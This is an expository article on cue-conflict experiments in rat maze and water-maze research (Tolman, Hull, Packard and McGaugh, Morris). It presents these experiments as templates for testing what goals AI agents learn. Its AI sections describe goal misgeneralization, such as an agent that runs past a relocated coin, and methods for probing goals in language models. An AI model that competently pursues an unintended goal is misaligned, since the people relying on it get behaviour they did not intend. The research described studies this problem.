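# Cue-conflict experiments in animal learning as templates for testing AI goals

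## How conflicting cues reveal what a learner has learned

A cue-conflict test is an experiment to find out which cues a trained animal or machine uses to choose an action. During training, several cues all indicate the correct action. The experimenter then changes the situation so that the cues indicate different actions, and observes which one the learner takes. By the 1940s, psychologists were using the method on rats in mazes, in a dispute over whether the animals learn maps or movements. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now run similar tests on image classifiers, game-playing agents and language models.

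Take a maze shaped like a T. A rat starts at the foot, facing north, runs up the stem and has to choose an arm. Food always lies at the end of the right-hand arm. That arm also points east, its end always occupies the same spot in the room, and a striped card stands beside the food. After enough runs the rat goes straight to the food every time, and there are at least four things it could have learned:

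- to turn right at the junction (a response strategy, meaning the same body turn whatever the starting point);
- to head east (a direction strategy, which would hold wherever the maze stood);
- to go to one location in the room, fixed by the windows, the door and the shelves (a place strategy);
- to approach the card, which then serves as a beacon, a visible object at the target.

Each of these produces the same run, so a perfect score does nothing to tell them apart.

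A cue is any feature of a situation that a learner could use to choose an action. Cues are confounded when they always indicated the same action in training, so success does not show which one the learner used. Confounding can also be partial. In the image experiments of *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), the experimenters set the probability that the texture in a training picture agrees with the object. The two cues are fully confounded if that probability is 1. If it is lower, they conflict in some training pictures, and the network gets feedback on those conflicts.

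Observing more of the same behaviour does not help to show what a learner has learned. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give an example with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure varies. They describe two causal models of the illness that give identical frequencies of blood pressure and recovery under either treatment. They then suppose that every patient also takes a drug that fixes blood pressure at one level. Under the first model, treatment A now works for one patient in five and treatment B for four in five. Under the second, A works for four in five and B for two in five. The AI would have behaved the same in training whichever model it had learned, so no number of records from before the drug could show which one it held. Once patients take the drug, it would prescribe B if it had learned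 the first model and A if it had learned the second.

### From candidates to a test

The experimenter lists the possible explanations of what the learner has learned, finds a test in which they predict different behaviour, and observes which prediction holds.

A cue-conflict test can only distinguish between the explanations the experimenters have listed. Goodman's historical review *Place vs. Response Learning* (2021) reproduces the list that the psychologist Edward Tolman and two colleagues drew up in 1946 of what their rats might have learned: to run on paths with certain features (such as a pattern of knotholes), to turn right, or to go to the place where the food was. Tolman's group dropped the first explanation, since earlier work suggested that rats make poor use of cues inside a maze, and tested the other two against each other. Their list left out heading in a constant direction.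 Three critics pointed out in 1949 that the rats Tolman credited with learning a place could have been doing this, as Hamilton, Akers and colleagues recount in *The Relative Influence of Place and Direction in the Morris Water Task* (2008).

Finding a discriminating test is a matter of geometry. Suppose the experimenter adds a fourth arm to the T, opposite the stem, and starts the rat from there, facing south. A right turn now leads west, while the old food spot still lies to the east. With only two arms to choose from, however, any one rearrangement can sort the candidates into two groups at most, so four candidates need at least two tests. Two are enough if the experimenter chooses them well:

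| What the rat learned | Training | Test A: start from the north, card moved to the west arm | Test B: start from the south, whole maze shifted east so that its west arm ends at the old food spot, card at that spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn right | East arm | West arm | East arm |
| Head east | East arm | East arm | East arm |
| Go to the old spot | East arm | East arm | West arm |
| Approach the card | East arm | West arm | West arm |

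The four rows are the same in training, but each has a different pattern across the two tests. The table assumes that a rat always follows a single cue, which real rats may not do.

In *An Assessment of Response, Direction, and Place Learning*, Whyte (2009) also had three strategies to tell apart: turn, direction and place. Rats learned to swim through a flooded T-maze to a platform hidden just under the surface, always by the same route. Whyte then split them into four groups and rearranged the maze differently for each. For instance, shifting the maze sideways set place against turn and direction, while shifting it and starting the rat from the opposite side set direction against turn and place.

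The experimenter tests which prediction holds with a probe trial, which is usually unrewarded and rare so that it reveals what the animal has learned without teaching it anything new. If one of the arms held food, the rat would learn during the test which cue now led to it, and if the cues conflicted often, the rat would learn about the conflicts. Whyte gave each rat 64 training trials and two probe trials with no platform in the maze. The first probe was the fifth trial of its day and followed a day of eight ordinary trials, so the rats could not predict it. The experimenter also has to avoid adding cues by accident. In the laboratory protocol *Apparatus design and behavioural testing protocol*, the experimenter turns the maze 180 degrees, leaves everything else in the room where it was, stands in the usual position, and wipes the identical-looking arms with ethanol so that no scent trail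 marks the old route.

The last ingredient is the readout, the measured behaviour from which the experimenter infers a strategy, such as the first arm the rat enters or the time it spends in each arm. These two measures can disagree. On the first probe in Whyte's shifted maze, four of the eight rats first entered the arm at the old location and four first entered the other arm. First choices alone would have suggested no preference, but over the full 60 seconds all eight rats spent more time in the arm that matched their trained turn and direction. The number of rats also matters, because a rat with no preference still has to enter some arm and may enter the predicted one by chance. Eight such rats would all enter the predicted arm first in about one in 256 experiments.

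A conflict test can show which cue a learner prefers without showing what it knows about the other. Goodman quotes the psychologist Frank Restle, who wrote in 1957 that "a rat in a maze will use all relevant cues", and a rat that turns right on the probe may still know where the food used to be. Research on image classifiers tests for this kind of knowledge separately. Geirhos and colleagues introduced the conflict test to that field in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), using pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022) describes a typical picture, the outline of a cat filled in with elephant skin. A network that answers "elephant" has preferred texture, but it might still recognize the cat if the skin were plain. *Early Cue Precision* therefore adds pictures that suppress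 one cue and leave the other, and *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) scores a network's preference between shape and texture separately from its sensitivity to each.

The picture tests also show how a badly designed conflict can mislead. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) argues that the "texture" in the original images also carried colour and pieces of outline. A network that seemed to follow texture may have been following those. An early maze experiment that Goodman describes had a similar problem. Its only landmark was a reflective disc outside the maze. Rats that followed the disc were counted as place learners, but they may simply have been running towards it.

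### Artificial agents as learners

An artificial agent can take the rat's place in these experiments. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes reinforcement learning as a process in which a learner in some state takes an action, moves to another state, and collects rewards or punishments along the way. A rat's reward is food, while an artificial agent's is a number that the designers' program computes, and training adjusts the agent so that the long-run total rises. Training produces a policy, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) defines as a rule, possibly involving chance, that picks the next action given everything that has happened so far. In current agents, the policy is usually a neural network.

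Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, built a setting similar to the T-maze with its card. Their agents see an eight-by-eight maze from above and move one square at a time. Reaching the target object earns 1 point, every other step subtracts 0.1, and the attempt ends after 200 steps. If an agent trains only on red crosses, colour and shape are confounded, and the agent could be seeking either. In the tests, each maze holds two objects, and some pairs put the cues in conflict, such as a red ring and a black cross. The researchers record which object the agent reaches first. Shape tended to influence the agents' choices more than colour did.

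Brown and Young ran 27,600 tests on each agent, 100 for each of 276 pairs of objects, while each of Whyte's rats had only two. They could run this many because a researcher can fix a policy's weights so that testing doesn't change it. A rat keeps learning during a probe trial, even when the experimenter withholds the reward.

Such numbers can mislead, though, because thousands of runs by one agent are still the behaviour of one individual. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization* that two versions of the same network can both do well in training but behave differently in the test. Which version training produces depends partly on what this kind of network learns most readily and partly on chance, which affects both the network's starting values, set by a number called the seed, and the training that follows. Agents trained from different seeds therefore correspond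 roughly to different animals, and a claim about what a training method produces requires testing several of them.

AI researchers worry about confounded cues because a capable agent may use its skills to follow the wrong one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) uses the term goal misgeneralization for an agent that keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. For example, an agent trained to fetch a coin at the end of each game level runs past the coin when it is placed elsewhere. The term does not cover an agent that fails to act competently in the new levels.

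### Three questions in the word "goal"

Maze researchers often call the food site "the goal", AI researchers use the word for whatever an agent seems to pursue, and in ordinary speech a goal is something a person has in mind. Asking what a learner's goal is can therefore mean asking which cue controls its behaviour, which outcome it acts for, or whether it represents that outcome. A cue-conflict test directly addresses which cue controls behaviour, but the other two questions need further tests.

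Suppose the probe trials have shown that a rat finds its food by turning right. It may be running for the food, or out of habit, regardless of the food. To find out, the experimenter can make the food worthless, for example by pairing it with illness somewhere else, and then put the rat back in the maze with no food there. If the rat now runs less, it was running for the food, and if it runs as readily as before, the run has become a habit. The direction of its turn can't settle this, because a rat that has learned a turn and a rat that has learned a place could each be running for either reason.

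Dolan and Dayan call an action goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of what the action brings about and the animal wants that result when it chooses. Balleine, in *Hierarchical Action Control*, turns both criteria into tests. A goal-directed action changes when its consequences lose their value, and also when it stops causing them, as when food arrives whether or not the rat presses a lever. Much of this work uses levers because mazes are awkward for these tests. Dolan and Dayan note that a rat's path through a maze may depend on a special faculty for geometry, or on a tendency to approach whatever has accompanied food, largely regardless of whether approaching achieves anything.

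Amin and Singh describe a formal counterpart for AI agents in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They study an observer who tries to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. One environment may leave several rewards equally plausible, so the observer can choose further environments, much as an experimenter chooses probes. In principle, this can identify what the agent is maximizing. But Arghal, Chen and colleagues, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), list the assumptions behind this argument, including that the agent maximizes its reward perfectly and generalizes without error to every new environment. They doubt that agents built on language models meet those conditions.

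Bouton, in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes goal-directed actions as ones an animal performs with a representation of the goal in memory, and habits as ones it performs without. That representation is internal, but in animals the evidence for it is still behavioural. If a rat has met the spoiled food only outside the maze and still holds back when the maze is empty, it must represent the food and its current value. AI researchers often set aside the question of whether the learner represents a goal. The definition of goal misgeneralization that Shah and colleagues use requires only that the agent behave as though it were pursuing a goal, not that it represent one.

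Researchers can also look for goals inside a neural network. Rajcic and Søgaard, in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), contrast inferring goals from behaviour with searching for them in a model's internal states, and note that both approaches presuppose a list of possible goals. Arghal and colleagues examined the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, as it moved through a text grid towards a marked square. They trained small classifiers to infer the grid's layout from that activity. (Such classifiers are also called probes, but are unrelated to probe trials.) The classifiers' best guess at the marked square was on average less than two steps off, even on the largest grids. However, when the researchers replaced the activity with activity from a grid whose target or agent was elsewhere, the model's choice of action changed only if they did so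 in all layers at once. The prompt had already marked the target, and the classifiers could also recover the walls, though less reliably. Finding the target's location inside the network shows that the model has taken in the map, which it would need to do whether or not its goal was to reach that square.

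## Place or turn in the T-maze and plus-maze

Psychologists first tested place against turn to settle a dispute between Clark Hull (*Principles of Behavior*, 1943) and Edward Tolman (*Purposive Behavior in Animals and Man*, 1932) about what learning is.

Hull built on the work of Edward Thorndike, who held that a satisfying result strengthens the link between a stimulus and the response that preceded the result, while an annoying result weakens that link. Hull turned this idea into formulas in which an animal's likelihood of responding depended on its drive (hunger, for instance) and the strength of the habit. If a hungry rat hears a tone, presses a lever and gets food, its hunger drops and the link between tone and lever grows stronger. After enough repetitions, the tone sets off the press automatically, even in a rat that is not very hungry. In a maze, the sight and feel of the junction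 would come to set off a turn in the same way, without the rat needing to know where the food was. Goodman, in *Place vs. Response Learning*, quotes Hull's advice to think of an animal as a self-maintaining robot made of materials as unlike our own as possible. Hull meant this to guard against reading human thoughts and feelings into rats.

Tolman thought that rats learn how the things around them are related, such as that an alley leads to a junction and that food lies beyond it, under the window. He later called this knowledge a cognitive map. A rat with a map could work out a route it had never run, and Tolman's laboratory reported that some rats found shortcuts.

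Both theories explain why a trained rat runs to the food, but their supporters disagreed about whether rats more naturally learn a location or a turn. Tolman's supporters expected rats to learn the location faster and to rely on it when either would work. Hull's supporters expected the opposite.

### Three ways to separate place from turn

In 1946, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish tested the prediction about speed using a plus-maze, which has four arms in a cross. The rats started from either of two opposite arms, say north and south, and looked for food in the other two.

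In the place task, the food stayed in one arm, such as the east. A rat starting from the south had to turn right to reach it, and a rat starting from the north had to turn left. In the response task, the food moved so that the same turn always led to it. If the correct turn was right, the food was in the east arm when the rat started from the south and in the west arm when it started from the north. The criterion for each rat was ten correct runs in a row. Whyte reports that all the rats on the place task met it, but only three of the eight on the response task did so within 72 trials. Tolman's group concluded that rats can learn both, but that going to a place is "simpler and more primitive" than making a turn.

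The experiment showed that one problem was easier than the other. The conclusion about what is natural to a rat depended on the assumption, common at the time, that animals learn fastest by their dominant kind of learning. Only one strategy worked in each task, so no rat could choose freely between the two strategies.

The response task also penalized rats for remembering places. The food moved between arms, so a rat that returned to where it had last eaten would be wrong whenever its starting point had changed. Slow learning on this task could therefore mean that rats are poor at learning turns, or that their strong memory for places interferes. A later experiment by Chang and Gold, described in *Place vs. Response Learning*, favours the second explanation, because rats learned the response task more slowly when the experimenters added objects around the maze. The place task also had a weakness,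 since its rats always ran in the same compass direction, as Tolman's critics pointed out in 1949.

In 1948 Hugh Blodgett and McCutchan described a task that a rat could solve by place or by turn. The start arm and the food arm stayed the same throughout training, and the surroundings were uniform except for a ten-inch reflective disc just outside the maze. For the test, the experimenters moved the disc to the opposite side of the room. A rat that had used the disc to find the food should now enter the other arm, while a rat that had learned a turn should turn as before. Most of the rats turned as before, and Blodgett and McCutchan concluded that the tendency to turn was stronger.

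This design, now called the dual-solution task, improved on the 1946 experiment because the rats chose which strategy to use. But with a single movable cue, the experiment could not show whether they had a map. Running towards a disc is the kind of stimulus-response link Hull had in mind. Tolman's maps consisted of relations among many things, such as a spot being under the window and to the left of the radiator, and a lone disc offers very few such relations to learn.

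The other outcome was also ambiguous. The experimenters had moved the disc but not the maze or the starting point, so the trained turn still took a rat to the spot where it had always eaten. A rat that kept track of that spot by some other means, such as a faint sound, would have gone there and been classified as a response learner. The uniform surroundings made this unlikely but did not rule it out.

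Later experimenters kept Blodgett and McCutchan's training but changed the test. They left several objects in fixed positions around the room and, on the probe trial, started the rat from the arm opposite its usual one, so that the trained turn led away from the old food site. This became the standard test. *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus-maze* (Kosaki, Pearce and McGregor, 2018) traces it to a 1947 experiment by Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish.

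The new starting point also rules out an explanation that the 1946 place task left open. A rat trained from two starting points could learn two separate habits, turning right when it sees one view and left when it sees the other, without knowing where the food is. In the opposite-start probe, the rat has never been rewarded for any turn from that side, so if it reaches the old food site, it can't be repeating a rewarded turn. It could still be running in its usual compass direction.

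### Numbing one part of the brain

The best-known use of the opposite-start probe came half a century after the original dispute. *Inactivation of hippocampus or caudate-nucleus with lidocaine differentially affects expression of place* (Packard and McGaugh, 1996) tested whether place and turn depend on different parts of the brain. It examined the hippocampus, which is important for memory of places, and the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain involved in habits.

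Rats ran four training trials a day for 14 days, always from the same start box to the same baited arm. Each rat also had two probe trials from the opposite side, one on day 8, after 28 training trials, and one on day 16, after 56. Three minutes before each probe, the experimenters injected either lidocaine or salt water into one of the two brain regions, on both sides of the brain. Lidocaine is a local anaesthetic that temporarily silences nearby nerve cells. The salt water was a control for the effects of the injection itself.

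| Injection before the probe | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Salt water | Place | Turn |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | No preference | Turn |
| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | Place | Place |

The rats that received salt water went to the old food site on day 8 and repeated their trained turn on day 16. The maze was the same in both probes, so the extra week of practice had changed which strategy controlled their behaviour.

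The rats with a numbed caudate nucleus still went to the food site on day 16. Lidocaine given three minutes before a test can't teach a rat where food used to be, so the rats must have kept that knowledge through the second week, while the habit of turning controlled what they did. An observer who saw only the rats injected with salt water could have wrongly concluded that two weeks of training had erased the memory of the place. In *Place Versus Response Learning Revisited in the Brain*, Packard writes that blocking the caudate system "un-masked" this memory.

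On day 8, after 28 trials, the turning habit was apparently still weak or absent. If it had been strong, rats with a numbed hippocampus should have relied on it, just as rats with a numbed caudate nucleus later relied on place. Instead they showed no preference. The rats given salt water therefore showed a clear preference on both days, even though the strategy they didn't use was mostly unavailable on day 8 and fully available on day 16.

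The results also make it hard to argue that lidocaine simply confused the rats, because confusion should have disrupted both strategies wherever the drug was injected. Numbing the hippocampus removed the preference for place on day 8 but did not affect the learned turn on day 16. Numbing the caudate nucleus did not affect the preference for place on day 8 but removed the learned turn on day 16.

Packard followed this up in 1999 by trying to strengthen each kind of learning. After training sessions early in the experiment, he injected rats with glutamate, a chemical that nerve cells use to excite one another. Rats that received it in the hippocampus went to the place on both probes, so they did not show the later shift to turning. Rats that received it in the caudate nucleus were already turning on day 8. Because the injections came after the day's runs, they could not have affected those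 runs, and probably acted on how the brain stored what it had just learned. The two kinds of learning seem to compete, and an experimenter can strengthen either one, so the shift from place to turn is evidently not a fixed sequence. Computer modellers have since tried to reproduce this competition.

### Testing each strategy on its own

Brain injections are one way to find out what a rat knows about the strategy it does not use. Another is to test each strategy where the other does not help.

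In *Place versus response learning revisited*, Gibson and Shettleworth trained rats in a radial maze, in which arms run out from a central platform like the spokes of a wheel. The rats could solve the task either by place or by turn. Gibson and Shettleworth then rearranged the maze in several ways to test place learning and response learning separately. Well-trained rats did well on both. This result agrees with the lidocaine results, and the experiment needed no surgery.

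Many theories of learning hold that cues compete, so an animal that already has one good predictor of food learns less about a second one, an effect called blocking. If rats learn place and turn in parallel, in separate brain systems, neither should block the other. But Gibson and Shettleworth found that rats that had already learned a response were worse at learning the place. The two kinds of learning can go on together, but they aren't independent, and the order in which an animal meets the cues matters.

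*Place vs. Response Learning* describes a radial maze adapted for people. In a virtual maze with eight arms, a participant first collects hidden objects from the four arms that are open. All eight arms then open, and the participant has to visit only the four that were blocked before. Participants can choose arms by using landmarks around the maze or by memorizing a series of turns. The experimenters then hide the landmarks. A participant who now makes many errors had been relying on them, and one who makes few is classed as a response learner, meaning someone who relied on the turns. This test removes a cue instead of putting two cues in conflict. It also can't identify someone who had learned both the landmarks and the turns, because that person would make few errors and be classed as a response learner.

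### How reliable is the shift?

Ritchie and two colleagues in 1950 and Hicks in 1964 had already reported the move from place to turn that Packard and McGaugh saw in rats. Chang and Gold tracked the change more closely in 2003. According to Whyte, they gave rats 100 training trials, with an opposite-start probe after every 20. Five of the six rats went to the place on the first probe, and turning was more common on all four later ones. The timing fits the lidocaine experiment well, since across the two experiments place was ahead at 20 and 28 trials and turn was ahead from 40 onwards. But six rats is a small sample. If each had picked an arm at random, five or more would have gone to the place on the first probe about one time in nine.

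Cahill, Vousden and colleagues (2018), in *Knockdown of zif268 in the Posterior Dorsolateral Striatum Does Not Enduringly Disrupt*, expected the same shift but did not find it. They needed rats with a firm turning habit to study how the brain stores habits, so they adapted Packard and McGaugh's procedure, keeping the four trials a day and the probes on days 8 and 16. Their 12 rats split evenly between place and turn on both probes. Eight of the 12 changed strategy between the probes, and since the totals stayed the same, four must have switched in each direction.

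That is about what chance would produce. If twelve rats chose at random on both days, six would change arms on average, and eight or more would do so in roughly one experiment out of five. A single choice is the usual basis for calling an individual rat a "place learner", but it is weak evidence. The label may fairly describe a group in which nearly every rat goes the same way, but when a group splits evenly, the experimenter can't tell whether half the rats have each strategy or all of them are undecided.

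Cahill and colleagues then trained another 16 rats for 21 days (84 trials). A significant majority still went to the place, although by the usual account rats trained this long should have been firmly habitual, repeating the turn.

Kosaki and colleagues also found no clear early preference. After an average of about 38 training trials, 14 of their rats went to the place and ten repeated the turn, a difference that chance could easily produce. They offer several reasons why their rats relied less on place than Packard and McGaugh's had. The objects around the room were inconspicuous, and a light directly overhead lit the maze evenly, so it didn't help the rats tell one side from another. Rats that chose the wrong arm were also not allowed to walk back and find the food. Seven of the 31 rats never learned the task in the time allowed and had no probe trials, so the counts describe only the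 quicker learners.

### What tips the balance

By the late 1950s, several laboratories had run the plus-maze tasks and obtained contradictory results. Goodman's *Place vs. Response Learning* lists the conditions that turned out to affect the results, including some that researchers have found since.

The amount of training is one of them, with the exceptions above. Gardner and colleagues found in 2013 that rats did not shift to turning if they had to work on a separate memory problem throughout training. So what else the animal is doing while it practises matters, as well as the number of repetitions.

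Rats learn a place quickly when trials are 30 seconds apart and slowly when they are 15 to 30 minutes apart, but they learn a turn better with the longer gaps. Cahill's rats had trials 30 seconds apart in a room with many objects, which may help explain why so many of them still went to the place after three weeks. Packard and McGaugh's room also had plenty to see, so this would not explain why their rats behaved differently, unless their trials were more widely spaced.

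Rats rely more on place in visually rich surroundings and more on turn in bare ones. This explains much of the early disagreement, since Blodgett and McCutchan tested rats in uniform surroundings with one disc. The surroundings affect both how fast rats learn the separate place and turn tasks and which strategy they choose when either would work.

Stress makes rats rely more on a learned turn and less on a learned place. Experimenters have shown this by restraining rats, exposing them to the smell of a predator, and playing a tone the rats had learned to associate with a shock. Stress hormones and anxiety-causing drugs have the same effect, and anti-anxiety drugs can prevent it. Studies of people on comparable tasks have found a similar effect. Goodman suggests that much of the effect may be indirect. Doses that speed up learning a turn also slow down learning a place, so stress may mainly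 weaken memory for places, leaving rats to rely more on the habit of turning.

Sex may also matter, but the evidence conflicts. In some experiments, only male rats switched from place to turn with practice, while females preferred place when their oestrogen was high and turn when it was low. In other experiments, females showed no preference at any stage of the oestrous cycle. Whyte, Cahill and Kosaki all used male rats, so sex doesn't explain why their results differ.

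Tolman anticipated much of this in 1948, when he distinguished broad maps, which would let an animal take shortcuts or start from a new place, from narrow "strip-maps" that cover a single route. He thought that brain damage, too few cues, too much repetition, and very strong motivation or frustration would all produce narrow maps. An animal with a narrow map would act much like one that had learned a turn. Tolman's list of conditions has held up well, but the lidocaine results count against his explanation of the effect of repetition. If practice had narrowed the rats' maps, numbing the caudate nucleus on day 16 should not have made them go to the food from a starting point they had never used in training. Practice had left their knowledge of the place intact, but that knowledge no longer controlled what they did.

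### The reverse order in water

Many laboratories now use flooded mazes like Whyte's, in which rats learn faster and the experimenters don't have to keep them hungry. But rats in water often use the strategies in a different order. *Place vs. Response Learning* cites one experiment in which swimming rats had no preference between place and turn, and several in which they first repeated the turn and switched to place only with more training, the reverse of what Packard and McGaugh saw. Whyte's rats also favoured turn and compass direction over place.

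Goodman suggests that the stress of swimming may be part of the reason. This fits the early preference for turning, since stress also favors turning in dry mazes. It can explain the later move to place only if the stress wears off as the rats get used to the water, which is plausible and could be checked by measuring stress hormones over the course of training. The flooded tasks seem to depend on the same brain regions as the dry ones, so it would be hard to attribute the difference to a separate kind of learning.

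The water experiments count against any general rule that animals navigate first by map and later by habit. Even the weaker claim that practice shifts animals towards habit holds only under some conditions. An experimenter who runs a single probe learns which strategy was in control at that point in training and in that kind of maze, but can't safely assume that the same strategy would be in control after longer training or in a different maze.

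### Restle's verdict

Frank Restle reviewed the controversy in 1957 and concluded that the question was badly put. He wrote that nothing in a rat's nature makes it a place learner or a response learner. How much each kind of cue matters depends, in his view, on how much of it the surroundings provide and how well the animal can sense it. He thought further experiments meant to settle the matter would be "fruitless". Most psychologists seem to have agreed, since few such studies appeared in the following decade.

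Restle was right that rats are not simply place learners or turn learners. Later experiments have found more conditions that change the preference between place and turn, and the lidocaine and radial-maze results show that a single rat can hold both strategies at once.

However, his explanation of what decides between them was too narrow. He emphasized the cues and the animal's senses, but these were the same for Packard and McGaugh's rats on day 8 and day 16. The rats had had more practice by day 16. Spacing and stress can also change the preference, even when every object in the room stays in place. His remark that a rat will use all relevant cues also needs qualifying, since Gibson and Shettleworth's rats learned less about a place if they already knew a response that worked.

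Restle's forecast that further experiments would be fruitless held up worst. They did stop for a time, but neuroscientists later used the same mazes to study which brain systems support each kind of learning. Tolman and Hull had each described something that rats do. Packard thinks the mistake was trying to fit all learning into one theory, when the brain has more than one system for it. Researchers have not settled how separate the roles of these systems are. The outer part of the striatum, the larger structure that includes the caudate nucleus, supports habits, and many researchers believe that it gradually takes over from the inner part as an action becomes routine. *Coding Dynamics of the Striatal Networks During Learning* challenges this view, reporting that in rats learning a spatial task, nerve cell activity in both parts supported performance at every stage.

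## Moved landmarks and moved pools in the water maze

A rat in a plus-maze has only two arms to choose from, but in an open pool it can swim anywhere, so experimenters can learn much more about what it has learned from where it searches. Richard Morris developed the standard pool task at the University of St Andrews and first published it in 1981. Morris (2008), in *Morris water maze*, describes a round pool, usually 1.5 to 2 metres across, with water at about 25°C, cool enough that a rat wants to get out. To escape, the rat has to find a platform 10 to 15 centimetres wide. The top of the platform is about 1.5 centimetres below the surface, hidden by milk or latex in the water.

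The platform stays in one place, but the experimenter releases the rat from different points around the edge. After a dozen or so trials, most rats swim almost straight to the platform from any starting point. On a probe trial, the experimenter removes the platform and lets the rat swim for a minute. A well-trained rat heads for where the platform was and crosses the spot repeatedly before it looks elsewhere.

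The rat can't use the platform as a beacon because it can't see it, and it can't repeat a fixed turn because its starting point keeps changing. That seemed to leave only a place strategy, in which the rat knows where the platform is relative to the door, the posters and other things in the room. Rats' behavior on the platform fitted this idea. They often rear up and look around after climbing out, stop as they get used to the task, and start again if the experimenter moves the platform. In 2021, *Place vs. Response Learning* still described the standard task as requiring rats to learn a location from the objects around them.

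This argument works by elimination, and it left out an explanation that maze researchers had already found.

### Turning the landmarks

An experimenter can test whether objects in the room guide the rat's search by drawing a curtain around the pool, hanging landmarks inside the curtain, and later turning them all around the pool by the same angle. If the search turns with the landmarks, they control it. If the search stays where it was, the rat is using something the experimenter didn't move, such as a noise from the corridor. Commins (2005) recounts that Morris found the search turned with the landmarks.

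In a dry-land experiment, Harland, Wood and Dudchenko (2015), in *The Head Direction Cell System and Behavior*, trained 14 rats to dig for a piece of chocolate cereal in one of 16 cups of sand, spaced evenly around the inside of a walled cylinder. The only landmark was a vertical strip of lights. The food always lay at the same angle from the lights but never right beside them, so a rat couldn't find it just by running to them. With the lights in their usual position, the rats dug in an average direction of 354.7°, on a scale that put the correct cup at 360°. When the experimenters turned the lights by 90°, the average moved to 86.2°.

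The experimenters left both the old cup and the new one empty on only the first of the five turned trials, so the rats may have had some feedback on the other four. The rats also had plenty of practice at following the lights, which the experimenters moved to a different part of the wall before every training session.

In a pool, the effect can be much less clear. In *Retention of cue-based associations in the water maze is time-dependent*, McGauran, Harvey and colleagues (2004) hung two lamps and a sheet of black paper around a curtained pool with a platform in its north-eastern part. Fifteen rats had 16 training trials over four days and a probe trial a week later. Before the probe trial, the experimenters rotated the landmarks by 180° for eight of the rats. All the rats started from the north-west, equally far from the old platform site and the site opposite it.

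In the first 30 seconds, the rats with unmoved landmarks spent 22.8% of their time near the old site and 2.6% near the opposite one, compared with 2.9% and 11.6% for the rats with turned landmarks. The second group had followed the landmarks across the pool, but their search there was only about half as concentrated, and the two groups differed significantly at the opposite site only between 20 and 30 seconds into the trial. In a further experiment, McGauran and colleagues turned the landmarks by 180° and also released the rats from an unfamiliar point. These rats searched neither site reliably, which shows that although the rats had linked the landmarks to the platform, the link was easy to disrupt.

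The experimenter can also be a landmark. In *Influence of Proximal, Distal, and Vestibular Frames of Reference*, an experimenter stood at a fixed spot beside the maze throughout training. When the landmarks were turned by 180°, the experimenter moved with them, in case the rats had been using that person to find their way.

### What a rotation cannot separate

Rotating the landmarks can show that they control where a rat searches without showing what the rat has learned from them. Suppose the platform is on the east side of the pool, halfway between the centre and the wall, and the main landmark is a chalkboard to the east. One rat might have learned the platform's exact spot in the room, fixed by its distances from the chalkboard and the other landmarks. Another might have learned to go to the side of the pool nearest the chalkboard and search at a certain distance from the wall. If the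 experimenter rotates the landmarks by 180°, both rats should search the same spot on the west side.

Rotating the landmarks by a different angle would not help. Let *c* be the centre of the pool, *p* the position of the platform, and *R* a rotation by any angle. The landmarks turn about *c*, so they now mark *c* + *R*(*p* − *c*). A rat that goes by the side of the pool and the distance from the wall also ends up there, because the pool is round and its centre hasn't moved. To separate the two strategies, the experimenter has to slide the pool and leave the landmarks where they are. If the pool moves by *d*, a rat that learned a spot in the room should still go to *p*, while one that learned a spot in the pool should go to *p* + *d*.

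Blodgett, McCutchan and Mathews, the critics of Tolman's place task, had used this idea in the T-maze in 1949. Hamilton and colleagues describe how they moved and turned the whole maze between trials, so that only one strategy led to food every time:

- For some groups the food was always in the same arm, left or right, while its direction and location in the room kept changing.
- For others it always lay in the same direction, such as east, which sometimes meant turning left and sometimes right.
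- One group always found it at the same spot in the room, but had to use different turns and directions to get there.

Rats that had to learn a turn or a direction made the fewest errors, and rats that had to learn a place made the most. Blodgett and his colleagues concluded that knowledge of places contributed almost nothing, and that a constant direction could explain Tolman's result.

Like Tolman's 1946 experiment, theirs compared separate problems and gave no rat a choice of strategy. The place problem may also have been hard because the rats couldn't easily tell the starting points apart. A rat that doesn't know where it is starting from can't work out which way to go, even if it remembers where the food is. Skinner and colleagues reported in 2003 that rats learned a place as well as they learned a direction when the starting points were easy to tell apart, which the experimenters achieved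 by spreading them out and carrying the rats to them along paths of different lengths.

### Sliding the pool

In experiments published in 2007, Hamilton and colleagues moved the pool itself. It was 1.5 metres across and stood on a frame with rollers, so they could push it around the room while it was full. They trained rats with the platform at a fixed spot, then slid the pool by 75 centimetres, its radius, and removed the platform. The platform's old spot in the room was still under water but now lay on the opposite side of the pool. *Preweanling Rats Solve the Morris Water Task via Directional Navigation*, by Akers, Candelaria and Hamilton, points out that navigating by place and navigating by direction can look identical unless the experimenter runs a test like this.

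A rat that had always found the platform on the east side of the pool had two choices after the pool was moved. It could go west to the same spot in the room as before (the absolute location), or east to the same position within the pool (the relative location), which was now 75 centimetres from anywhere the platform had been. The rats went to the relative location, whether they had been given 8 or 36 training trials. Akers and colleagues later found the same in rats only 24 days old, and seven of the eight went there first.

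In the first experiment of their 2008 paper, Hamilton and colleagues tested whether adult rats would learn the exact place with more practice. They gave 16 rats 240 training trials, roughly six times the usual number, over 20 days, and held a probe trial after 60, 120, 180 and 240 trials. Before each probe, they slid the pool for eight rats and left it in place for the other eight. All the rats started from points never used in training, equally far from the two locations. On all four probes, every rat in the shifted pool went first to the relative location, and every rat in the unshifted pool went first to the absolute one.

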